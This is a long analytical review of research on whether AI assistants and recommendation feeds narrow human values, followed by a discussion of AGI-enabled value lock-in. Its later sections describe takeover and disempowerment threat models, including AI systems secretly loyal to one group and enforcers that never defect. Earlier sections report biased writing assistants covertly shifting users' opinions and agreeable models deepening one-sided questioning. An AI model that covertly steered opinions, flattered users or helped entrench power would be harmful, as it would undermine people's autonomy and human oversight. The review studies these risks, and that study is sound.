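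Their best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to fall into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined answers from 43 of the original models, using another model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent of the answers and weaving in 3.3 per cent, and there were many rarer comparisons. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, although the answers were still very concentrated. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

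Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that, because they share a subject and usually a length and tone. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the first comparison suggested. One version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, describes the unrelated answers as only a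 reference for the scale.

Neither study established how varied people's answers would be. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, made that comparison with a much simpler test. He asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95 per cent of the time. When asked for any word, they said "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. In 20 categories, he could compare the models with the first answers American undergraduates gave around 2004. The top answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers on average, compared with 36 per cent of the students', and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Based on how often each group said "oak", three models asked for a tree would all give that answer about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for three students.

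The comparison is rough, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and a broader group of people would probably have varied more. Agreement about trees is also weak evidence of agreement on moral questions. The category closest to values was "virtue", where the most common answer, honesty, accounted for only 23 per cent, the lowest figure Parikh reports for a top answer. But he also cites work in which the Center for AI Safety found that models' values were nearly identical when the models had to choose between options.

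In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote short reviews, each citing at most ten of thirty real scientific papers, with the authors' names replaced and the citation counts hidden. The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23 and 30 per cent of the models' citations, compared with the 15.6 per cent expected from random choice. Models from different companies largely favoured the same papers, so even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the extra concentration. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no detectable shared preference, although one of them did most of the work. If models also share preferences about family matters, someone who consults three assistants may get much less varied advice than three independent opinions would provide.

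Training on ratings can turn a modest majority preference into a nearly constant habit, but it may not cause most of the convergence. Parikh examined three families of open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The models moved most towards the common answers when developers trained them on example replies, before the stages that used preferences or rewards. The base versions, which had learned only to predict text, already ranked the most common answer first in more than half of the categories.

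Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of a set of answers, and found that reward models matched the ratings less well when the raters disagreed. Raters would probably disagree on questions of values, such as what children owe their parents. If so, the training signal is least reliable on the questions where people most need to hear more than one view.

Models may nevertheless be getting more varied in what they tell people. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models about 155 topics and broke 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. They computed the effective number of distinct claims with the ecological measure Hodel and West used to count models. In every model family except Qwen, newer versions generally made more varied claims than older ones. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 web pages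 from a Google search. But hardly anyone reads 40 pages about a topic, so a person who usually stops at the second result might learn of more claims from a chatbot.

Parikh found no general trend across releases in models' one-word answers after accounting for model size. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several of the latest Claude models became less so. Users can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request, for instance by telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 to about 34 per cent, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. But models asked for something unusual often give the same alternative. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were durian.

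### What people write and say

Early experiments found that people's writing becomes more alike when they write with a language model's help. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser offered some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories more highly, but the stories resembled one another more than those written without help. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar loss of variety in essays that people wrote with a model tuned on human feedback. They traced the loss to the model's sentences, since the sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as before.

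This result is a reason to read the rest of the evidence with caution. If a hundred residents paste the same paragraph into letters about their parents' care, the letters will converge even if none of the residents has changed. Evidence that people themselves have changed therefore has to come from what they produce without a machine's help.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews research which found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. People can't paste words into an unscripted conversation, so some of them must have started using these words themselves. They may have picked them up from colleagues rather than from ChatGPT.

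Adopting a new word rarely means adopting a new standard. Someone can start saying "delve" without changing their views about their parents. But if people start to write about "setting boundaries" with a parent where they used to write about duty, they may have changed what they count as a reason. Word counts can't distinguish these cases. HotHardware's *Study Finds AI May Be Homogenizing Human Thought And Expression*, a report on a 2026 article in a Cell Press journal, describes strong warnings about uniform expression but also the researchers' admission that the long-term effects on thinking are unknown.

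### What people bring to a chatbot

Qiu and colleagues predicted, using a model and a simulation, that feedback loops would reduce the variety of opinion. They also looked for this loss in real conversations, using WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT, collected over about a year through a website that offered access to it. They removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same words as many others, because these probably came from software using the site as a free service. From the data they extracted about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", and arranged them in a tree with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. They then used a language model to pick out the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

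To measure variety, they take two concepts, $u$ and $v$, at random from what users wrote in some period and find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the size of the whole tree and $|\mathcal{T}_{uv}|$ the size of that branch, the diversity of the period is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{T}|/|\mathcal{T}_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |\mathcal{T}|}.$$

The score is 0 if all the concepts are identical, and 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both. In a tree of 5.4 million concepts, a score of 0.5 means that pairs typically share a branch of about 2,300 concepts.

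Qiu and colleagues tested two predictions: that diversity would fall over time, and that its trend would bend downwards whenever the site switched to a new version of the model, because each version had learned from more recent human data. To test the second, they fitted one curve to the period before a switch and another to the period after, and checked whether the slope changed at the switch. They reasoned that most other influences on what people write change gradually, so they wouldn't produce a sudden bend.

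| Test on value-laden concepts | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 conversations | Diversity rose |
| Bend at the GPT-3.5 update labelled 0613 | Downwards |
| Bend at the GPT-3.5 update labelled 0125 | Downwards, but other measures disagreed |
| Bend at the GPT-4 update labelled 0125 | Downwards |
| Change within individual heavy users after updates | Downwards, but not statistically significant |

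The first five results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. The bends are the best evidence for the hypothesis, since all three were in the direction Qiu and colleagues predicted. But the bend at the second GPT-3.5 update, labelled 0125, is less certain than it looks, because only one of the other five measures clearly confirmed it and one pointed upwards.

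The rise in diversity among GPT-3.5 conversations counts against the first prediction. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other, but they say this wouldn't explain why the difference was so large for value-laden concepts in particular. In their exploratory analysis, diversity tended to fall with use among heavy users and rise among light users. They suspect that light users who found the chatbot unhelpful stopped using it, and that new users gradually discovered more things to do with it.

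A change in who visited the site could also change the trend, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, accounting for each user's identity, language, stage of use and several other factors. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues regard both of those measures as secondary because they ignore how closely related the topics are. On the main measure, chance would produce a result this strong about 7 per cent of the time. The six measures also draw on overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate findings would be.

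Even a clear bend in the trend could have several explanations. An update changes a model's abilities, its tone and what it refuses to discuss at the same time as its training data. If the new version is better at coding, users may bring it more code and less politics. That would show that a product affects how people use it, but not that there is a loop in which the model is trained on users' views and repeats them back. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred, and call their evidence preliminary.

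The measure also counts what people mention rather than what they believe. The woman whose father had a stroke might ask forty questions about care one month and none about religion, and her score would fall although her values had stayed the same. Two residents who bitterly disagree about filial duty would score as similar because they mention the same concept. WildChat therefore gives modest evidence that the range of subjects people raised fell around some updates, but hardly any about the range of values they held. Its models are also now several generations old.

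### What people think

Experiments provide much firmer evidence that AI systems can change opinions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. He gave some of them a writing assistant biased towards one side. They were twice as likely as people without help to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

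Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Their abstract, in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers biased an autocomplete system on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Particle's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, people who saw the suggestions moved about half a point towards the suggested position on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they didn't accept the text, and most didn't notice. Warnings about the bias made no meaningful difference. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments for the same position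 did.

In Colburn's terms, this may well be covert influence, but an average shift of half a point doesn't show that opinions narrowed. If everyone moved half a point in the same direction, the spread of opinion would stay the same. The same average shift could also come from everyone moving the same fraction of the way towards the assistant's position, which would shrink the spread by that fraction. For example, if opinions averaged 3 and the assistant favoured 5, everyone would have moved a quarter of the way, and the spread would fall by a quarter.

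The researchers also chose the bias. Ordinary assistants might influence users' opinions much more weakly, or in different directions for different users. Studies of outputs find that models from rival companies often make similar choices, which makes a common direction more plausible. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest how opinions could converge, but they don't show that opinions have converged outside the laboratory.

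Most experiments on feeds test something closer to ordinary use. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found little effect on their political attitudes. In 2025, a team including Naijia Liu and Brandon Stewart reported four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a site the team had built with real YouTube videos. Making the recommendations more slanted or more balanced had limited effects on people's policy views. However, the exposures were short, and the team acknowledged that academic experiments can't reliably detect small effects.

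The Meta trials also couldn't determine whether the algorithm had shaped users' views before the researchers switched it off, as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) addressed this by testing the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks, which meant that some users changed feeds.

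*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative opinions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to believe that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, attributes this asymmetry to the new accounts that the algorithm led users to follow, which they kept following after the researchers turned it off.

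This is the best evidence so far that a feed algorithm's influence can persist after users switch it off. But the users who switched the algorithm off were mostly a different group from those who switched it on, so the study doesn't show that the same people's opinions shifted with the algorithm on and stayed shifted with it off. It also doesn't prove that the Meta trials missed an earlier effect, because Meta's algorithm may have had less influence than X's. And a conservative shift can narrow or widen the range of opinion in a population, depending on what people thought before.

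### Values and the readiness to revise them

The X study also shows the limits of the evidence about values. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than deeper political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The same could be true of values, but a seven-week study is too short to confirm it.

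In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed survey answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries and found that national values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. The gap grew most on questions of tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries diverged from much of the rest of the world. Over the same period, countries close to one another became more alike.

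The surveys can't show what AI assistants have done, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. They are evidence against the simple idea that shared media make the whole world agree. Television spread throughout this period and social media during its second half, yet the differences between countries grew. Social media feeds might still have reduced differences that would otherwise have grown even more, but showing this would require separate evidence.

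National averages can also hide narrowing inside a country. If nearly every family in a Danish town came to favour paid care for elderly parents, and nearly every family in a Pakistani town came to favour home care, the two towns' averages would move apart while each town lost most of its variety. A Danish child who wants to know another way of treating parents gains little from how people in Pakistan live if she never meets any of them.

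The last link, readiness to revise, has the least evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found in 2024 that people who researched a disputed topic by talking to a language model asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary web search. A model that agreed with them made this worse. Someone who only asks for support will have fewer chances to change her mind. But in the same year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

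Conspiracy theories are claims about facts, so neither result concerns values directly. Both suggest that the design of the conversation matters a great deal. In Costello's experiment, the researchers told the model to argue against the person's belief, which an assistant trained to please its users would seldom do unprompted. The writing experiments raise another difficulty. They found that people's views were very easy to change, but what matters here is readiness to change in response to reasons, and someone whose view follows whatever autocomplete proposes is no more open to reasons than someone who never changes her mind.

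### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these findings and still deny that values are narrowing. Models often repeat themselves, but people have always relied on sources that do. The relevant comparison is with the advice people would otherwise get. In 1975, a woman who wanted advice about an ageing parent might have asked her sister, a priest and a doctor, all of whom grew up in the same county. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer might still have told her about arrangements that none of the three had heard of.

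The measured effects on opinion are also modest. A difference of 4.7 percentage points means that about one person in twenty-one answered differently because of the algorithm. The writing experiments found larger shifts, but they used systems that researchers had deliberately biased, and they measured people's opinions soon after the writing task. Many effects of persuasion fade within weeks. Outside the laboratory, people hear from friends, opponents and several rival apps, and one source may undo the effect of another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that systematic reviews of research on social media echo chambers haven't reached a definite conclusion.

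Some of the evidence points towards widening. Wright and colleagues found that models' claims were becoming more varied. Value-laden concepts became more diverse in GPT-3.5 conversations, and national values diverged for four decades. A sceptic could add that people have had assistants for only a few years, and that somebody would probably have found an effect on values by now if it were both large and fast.

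This is a strong case against the claim that AI has already narrowed people's values. No study has shown that it has. The case gives less reason for confidence about the future, because few of the experiments could have detected a slow change. Suppose the spread of values shrank by half a per cent a month. Over a seven-week trial it would fall by about 0.8 per cent, which is far too little to detect, but after ten years it would be down by 45 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, but the evidence does not rule them out.

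The argument about better advice also fails to distinguish the number of views each person knows from the number held across the town. Suppose the town has ten groups of families, each with its own view of what children owe their parents, and members of each group rarely hear any other view. An assistant then presents the same three views to everyone, and people gradually adopt one of the three. Each resident now knows three views instead of one, but only three are held in the town, down from ten. The sceptic is right that each resident encounters more views, and the worried resident is right that the town has lost some. Studies that measure only one of these kinds of variety will keep appearing to contradict studies that measure the other.

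### A trial that could settle it

Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials and say that companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run them. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows. To settle the main disagreement, a trial would have to randomise whole towns, or other groups whose members talk to one another, rather than individuals. Much of the predicted narrowing depends on people influencing each other, which a trial of isolated users would miss.

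Four conditions would separate the main explanations:

| Condition | What residents use | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | An assistant that the developer regularly retrains on these residents' own conversations and ratings | The full mechanism |
| Open loop | The same assistant, retrained equally often on a fixed pool of conversations from before the trial | Whether learning from its own influence makes a difference |
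| Several views | The closed-loop assistant, with instructions to present serious alternatives when a question turns on values | Whether better design prevents narrowing |
| No assistant | Web search without AI summaries | The overall effect of assistants |

The open-loop condition addresses the problem with the WildChat bends, because residents in both of the first two conditions would get new versions of the assistant on the same dates. If values narrowed equally in both, the cause would be the assistant rather than the feedback loop.

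Such a trial would be large but possible. If researchers asked 100 people in each town to place themselves on a scale about duties to parents, and the answers were roughly bell-shaped, the estimate of their spread in one town would typically be off by about 7 per cent. Averaging over 50 towns in each condition would reduce this to about 1 per cent. The trial would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4 per cent difference in spread between two conditions, provided the towns were otherwise similar. Real towns vary, so the researchers would need to measure the spread before the trial and probably recruit more towns. But if the spread shrank by half a per cent a month, it would be about 16 per cent smaller after three years, which the trial could easily detect.

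Researchers should track the same people over time, because the spread of values across a town can reveal homogenisation but not anchoring. They should ask about conflicts between values, such as whether a daughter should give up a job she loves to nurse her mother, and then check what families actually do, to detect what Nguyen calls application capture.

To test whether residents are ready to revise their views, researchers could bring them together without their devices towards the end of the trial. Each resident would hear several good arguments against their own view, from people who disagree with one another, and one poor argument based on an invented statistic. The researchers would then reveal that the statistic was false. Residents who are open to reasons should reconsider more after the good arguments, and should undo any change based on the false statistic. Measuring only how far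 people's views moved would not distinguish this openness from suggestibility.

Finally, some closed-loop towns would stop using the assistant for six months while the researchers kept measuring. If values spread out again, the narrowing depended on continued use. If they didn't, the researchers would want to know what was holding them in place. On X, the accounts people followed seem to have had this effect.

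The no-assistant condition will be the hardest to maintain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small set of human answers for comparison, but gave up on using it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Residents without an assistant will also talk to cousins and colleagues who have one, which would make the conditions look more alike than they are. A company could avoid part of this problem by comparing only the first three conditions among its existing users. It would learn whether the loop matters and whether presenting several views helps, but not how its users would have turned out without an assistant. Because the company has an interest in the answer, it should publish the plan beforehand and let outsiders analyse the data.

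Three years is also a short time to study values that people mostly form when young. Researchers would learn most by including residents aged sixteen or seventeen and following up with them at thirty, when some of their parents will have begun to need help.

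## Whether narrowed values could become permanent

If a trial found that assistants had halved the diversity of values in a town, the town might still recover within a generation or two, as societies have recovered from much harsher pressure. Narrowing would matter far more if it were irreversible, and several writers think advanced AI could disable the forces that have reversed it so far.

### What has ended the dominance of values before

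When rulers die, their successors often want something else. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Within months of her death in 1558, Parliament had outlawed the Mass under her half-sister Elizabeth. Ordinary people's values also change, more slowly, as the young replace the old. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill recalls the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances mainly because older scientists die, and thinks moral progress may work the same way.

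Copying is also imperfect. A mother may think she taught her daughter to look after her parents, when the daughter learned not to shame them in front of the neighbours. Nobody notices the difference until a care home opens that the neighbours approve of, and the daughter can move her parents there without shaming them.

When one set of values dominates a region, rivals elsewhere can preserve alternatives. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. Yet by the 1560s the same region had many Protestants, whose ideas had come from Germany and Geneva. Shocks such as plagues and lost wars have also unsettled ruling values. Protestant ideas benefited from another shock, the printing press, which had made it possible to spread religious arguments in ordinary people's own languages, as Jedlička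 points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

Past changes in values don't guarantee future ones. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. In *What We Owe the Future* he also compares society to molten glass that may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls his pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious. Such comparisons can't show whether values will become permanent, because nobody knows whether history eventually settles like a roulette ball or keeps changing like the weather. The better test is to ask what could stop each force.

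### Two thousand years of Confucian dominance

MacAskill's best historical case concerns what children owe their parents. From about the sixth century BCE, many philosophies competed in China, and historians call them the Hundred Schools of Thought. A Happier World, a video series that retells his book, describes three of them. Confucians taught respect for parents and obedience to rulers, and judged acts by the relationship between the people involved, so a father could beat his son but not the reverse. The Mohists, their main rivals, thought people should care about others as much as themselves. Legalists thought people were selfish and wanted a strong state with heavy punishments.

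Legalism prevailed first, when the state of Qin, which favoured it, conquered the rest of China in 221 BCE. Around 213 BCE the Qin emperor ordered the burning of the other schools' books, which, according to World History Encyclopedia, survived only where people hid them at great personal risk. But the Qin dynasty fell after fifteen years. Confucianism became the state philosophy under Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty, who reigned from 141 to 87 BCE, and later dynasties kept it, with interruptions, until the last one fell in 1912.

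The Han succeeded where the Qin failed partly because they offered people careers. Emperor Wu founded an academy that trained officials in the Confucian classics, and in later centuries examinations on those texts became the main way into government. An ambitious family had reason to teach its sons Confucian values whatever the parents privately believed. The system outlasted about eighty generations in this period because schooling passed the values on to each new one. It also survived conquest, since the Manchus kept the examinations after taking Beijing in 1644.

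Imperfect copying changed the content of Confucianism a good deal. Buddhism attracted many people, including emperors, and partly influenced how twelfth-century Confucians read the old texts. But a body of texts, a way of choosing officials and some firm commitments, such as duty to parents, survived.

The system ended largely because of outside pressure. Britain and later Japan defeated China with industrial weapons, and many reformers blamed the old schooling for their country's weakness. The court abolished the examinations in 1905, and the last emperor abdicated in 1912. The Communists suppressed Confucianism after 1949, but it remained popular and is now reviving. Since 2013, a revised Chinese law has required adult children who live apart from their elderly parents to visit or contact them often.

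Two thousand years is still far from permanent. A system with a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. MacAskill chose one of the longest-lasting cases in history, so most ruling values presumably faced a higher yearly risk. That risk would have to be much lower for values to last much longer.

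### What *AGI and Lock-in* claims

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued more carefully in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, would make it feasible to hold some values in place for millions of years and plausibly trillions. Their argument has four main premises.

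The first is that computers can store detailed values without loss. A written constitution leaves a lot to interpretation, but a trained AI system can answer questions about cases its makers never considered. The system is also a file of numbers, so an institution can keep many copies, compare them regularly and repair any that differ from the majority. If each of $n$ copies has an independent chance $p$ of corruption in a year, the chance that most of them fail together is

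$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, a set of five copies has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, so it would almost certainly fail within a million years. A set of fifteen would have less than a one in a million chance of failing over that whole period, and families and schools have no comparable protection against failure.

The second premise is that someone can build an AGI that pursues the stored values. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant power would give the AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and would design all police and military systems to obey that constitution. Nobody can reliably build such an AGI today. But a failed attempt could still lead to lock-in if the AGI entrenched a goal that nobody chose.

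Third, the enforcers must not age or change their minds. An AGI that learns on the job could drift, so the institution would periodically reload the original version to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution. If a town council wrote a charter about frail parents, judges two centuries later could ask a simulation of the council what it had meant by "frail".

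The fourth premise is that nobody can overthrow the institution. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but machines built to obey the constitution would not refuse. Outside rivals would also have to be absent, too weak to interfere, or bound by a treaty that AGIs on both sides enforced.

Storage is the strongest of these premises, but redundancy only protects against independent failures. If the original AGI had a hidden fault, every copy would have it too. If one event could disable all the copies at once, the institution would have to keep the risk of that event below about one in ten million per year to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, however many copies it had. Finnveden and his co-authors could answer that an AGI would look for such faults and would have a very long time to find them. The fourth premise depends on politics as well as engineering, since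 some group must first win that much power or get nearly everyone to agree.

All this concerns whether lock-in is feasible. People could have the means to preserve one set of values for a million years and decide against it, just as governments that could build nuclear weapons have often chosen not to.

The argument also uses a broader definition of lock-in than an earlier one by Riedel, reported in *What is lock-in?*, in which a single top-level authority has values that never change. *AGI and Lock-in* counts values as locked in once powerful actors hold a much smaller range of them than seemed possible before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside that range. MacAskill likes this definition because it covers a ruler who could change their mind but won't. Everyone else in that society has still lost the means to revise its values.

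### From feasible to likely

MacAskill thinks it "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will shape the values of the very long-term future, although he isn't confident about any particular way this could happen. He expects the variance in how valuable the future will be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. That would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18 per cent, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

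Several of MacAskill's routes to lock-in would remove forces that have changed values in the past. He suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have staffed the Politburo and the police with the copies, and his death in 1953 would not have led to his successor denouncing him three years later. People might also learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences. Someone could make their faith unshakeable, or give themselves a desire to obey a teacher and a second desire to keep the first. Better forecasting would prevent some shocks, and new inventions would no longer disrupt a society that had already discovered nearly everything there is to discover.

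He thinks power could become entrenched well before such technologies are mature, through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government can probably hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If the chance of losing power in stage $k$ is $f_k$, the chance of never losing it is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-f_k),$$

which is above zero only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the risk is 5 per cent in the first stage and halves each time, the government has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 5 per cent in every stage, it eventually falls. But because each stage is twice as long as the last, it still has an even chance of surviving for about 80,000 years.

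This argument depends mostly on the assumption that success in one stage makes success in the next more likely. A government that used its first decade to build surveillance might also make enemies or promote flatterers, which would raise $f_2$. MacAskill answers that people in power have always tried to keep it and will soon have much better tools and advice. He also expects an early lead in AI to grow into dominance, because AI would speed up its own improvement. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 per cent. Lock-in by this route would also require concentrated power, an attempt at entrenchment and lasting success. If AGI had a 90 per cent chance of arriving this century, and each later step had a 60 per cent chance given the steps before it, the chance of lock-in would be about 19 per cent. The 90 and 60 per cent figures are invented, but they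 show how lock-in could be less likely than not and still far too likely to ignore.

### Losing influence without anyone choosing it

MacAskill's dictators want to keep their values in place. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how people could lose control without anyone intending it. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to run them. If machines become cheaper and better at most of this work, each firm or ministry has its own reasons to replace people, and human influence may fade as a result.

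Culture has so far needed people to create it, pass it on and live by it. This offers some protection, because a custom that ruins everyone who follows it tends to lose followers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems will take over more of this work and weaken the connection between what spreads and what is good for people. For example, if AI companions tell most of the stories about families, the stories that spread may be those that keep lonely people talking, whether or not they help anyone get along with their family. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the effects of economic power, culture and politics would reinforce one another until people's loss of influence was "effectively irreversible".

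People could permanently lose influence over their culture without value lock-in. Culture might change faster than ever, with no set of values dominating or lasting a decade, while people could no longer direct the changes or revise the values. The remedy would also differ, because replacing a dictator might restore people's influence over a locked-in society, but a disempowered society may have nobody to replace.

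### Whether commercial narrowing leads to lock-in

Feeds and assistants that narrow people's values would disable only some of the forces that end dominance. Permanence requires much more.

| What has ended dominance before | What would have to change | What commercial narrowing contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Death and new generations | Rulers who don't die, or control over what the young value | Children may grow up with the same assistants as their parents |
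| Imperfect copying | Exact storage and regular checks against the original | Little, because developers keep replacing models |
| Rivals outside | One dominant power, or defences that nobody can breach | Similar models in many countries leave fewer real alternatives |
| Shocks | Far better forecasting and protection, and eventually an end to new inventions | Little or nothing |
| Dissent at home | Enforcers who never defect, or people designed to approve | Fewer people know of an alternative |

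The main thing missing for permanence is anyone who resists change. Jedlička's example of technological lock-in is the railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty gauges before the Civil War, and afterwards one became standard. Different gauges persisted because conversion was expensive, but nobody was determined to prevent it. In 1886, most of the South's railways moved their rails within about two days. A town that regretted relying on one assistant would be in much the same position. Even if trust had passed the threshold at which early errors persist in Qiu and colleagues' model, a developer could retrain the assistant, or residents could stop using it.

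For narrowing to become permanent, someone would have to gain control while values were narrow and then prevent them from broadening again. *Here Are The Pathways* lists ways AI could help someone seize power, including better surveillance and AI systems secretly loyal to one person or group. Narrowing could make this easier, because fewer people would object to rules that already matched their opinions. It could also affect which values became permanent, because a dominant power that wanted popular support for its constitution would probably write in the values most people already held, including any that had become common only because of a feedback loop.

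MacAskill describes one route by which values could become permanent without a dictator. He expects that most of the beings people create in future will be AIs, and that their designers will choose their preferences. If the designers all choose the prevailing norms, the next generation will no longer bring new values, and those norms may last because nobody challenges them. Commercial narrowing would contribute most to this route, since it helps determine which norms prevail when the designing begins. But nearly all designers would have to make similar choices, and the beings they designed would have to make the same choices for their own successors.

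Narrowing makes permanent lock-in easier, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. A small group with strong enough enforcement could lock in its values over a population whose members held widely different values.

### Competition, replacement and resistance

Competition between companies and countries may also make narrowed values harder to lock in than these arguments suggest, since a user who dislikes one model's values can try another. Jedlička expects AI to develop differently in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, while Elon Musk has presented his company's chatbot Grok as "anti-woke".

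Competition doesn't guarantee lasting variety, however. Models from rival companies already make many of the same choices, and Hanson thinks competition would also make values converge, though more slowly than a world government would. MacAskill adds that a lasting stalemate could make the differences between countries permanent. If defence became much easier than attack, each country could keep its own values for ever without fear of conquest. Despite the variety between countries, a dissenter who couldn't leave would be as locked in as under a world government.

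Developers also replace their models often, which gives them regular chances to correct mistakes. But Jedlička calls early decisions about training and rules "foundational imprints" because they may leave traces in later models. A developer who releases a new model every six months has twenty chances in a decade to change its principles, but could copy them from the previous version each time. Replacement therefore prevents lock-in only while someone involved wants to change the principles and has the authority to do so.

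Drift raises a similar issue. Hanson expects the values of AI systems to drift as those of human descendants do, and under ordinary commercial conditions he may well be right. But an institution designed to last would keep a copy of the original system and restore it. A sceptic can object that a system from 2040 would have to learn a great deal before it could judge a dispute in 3040, and that learning might change its values. The institution could teach a fresh copy for each dispute and delete it afterwards, but whoever chose what to teach it could shift the verdicts without altering the stored values. This seems the most promising objection to the third premise.

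Jedlička's strongest objection is that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the problem worse, as if society would not organise against its own decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent opponents of AI have held hunger strikes and tried to poison training data. Psychologists also find that people often resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom, a response known as reactance.

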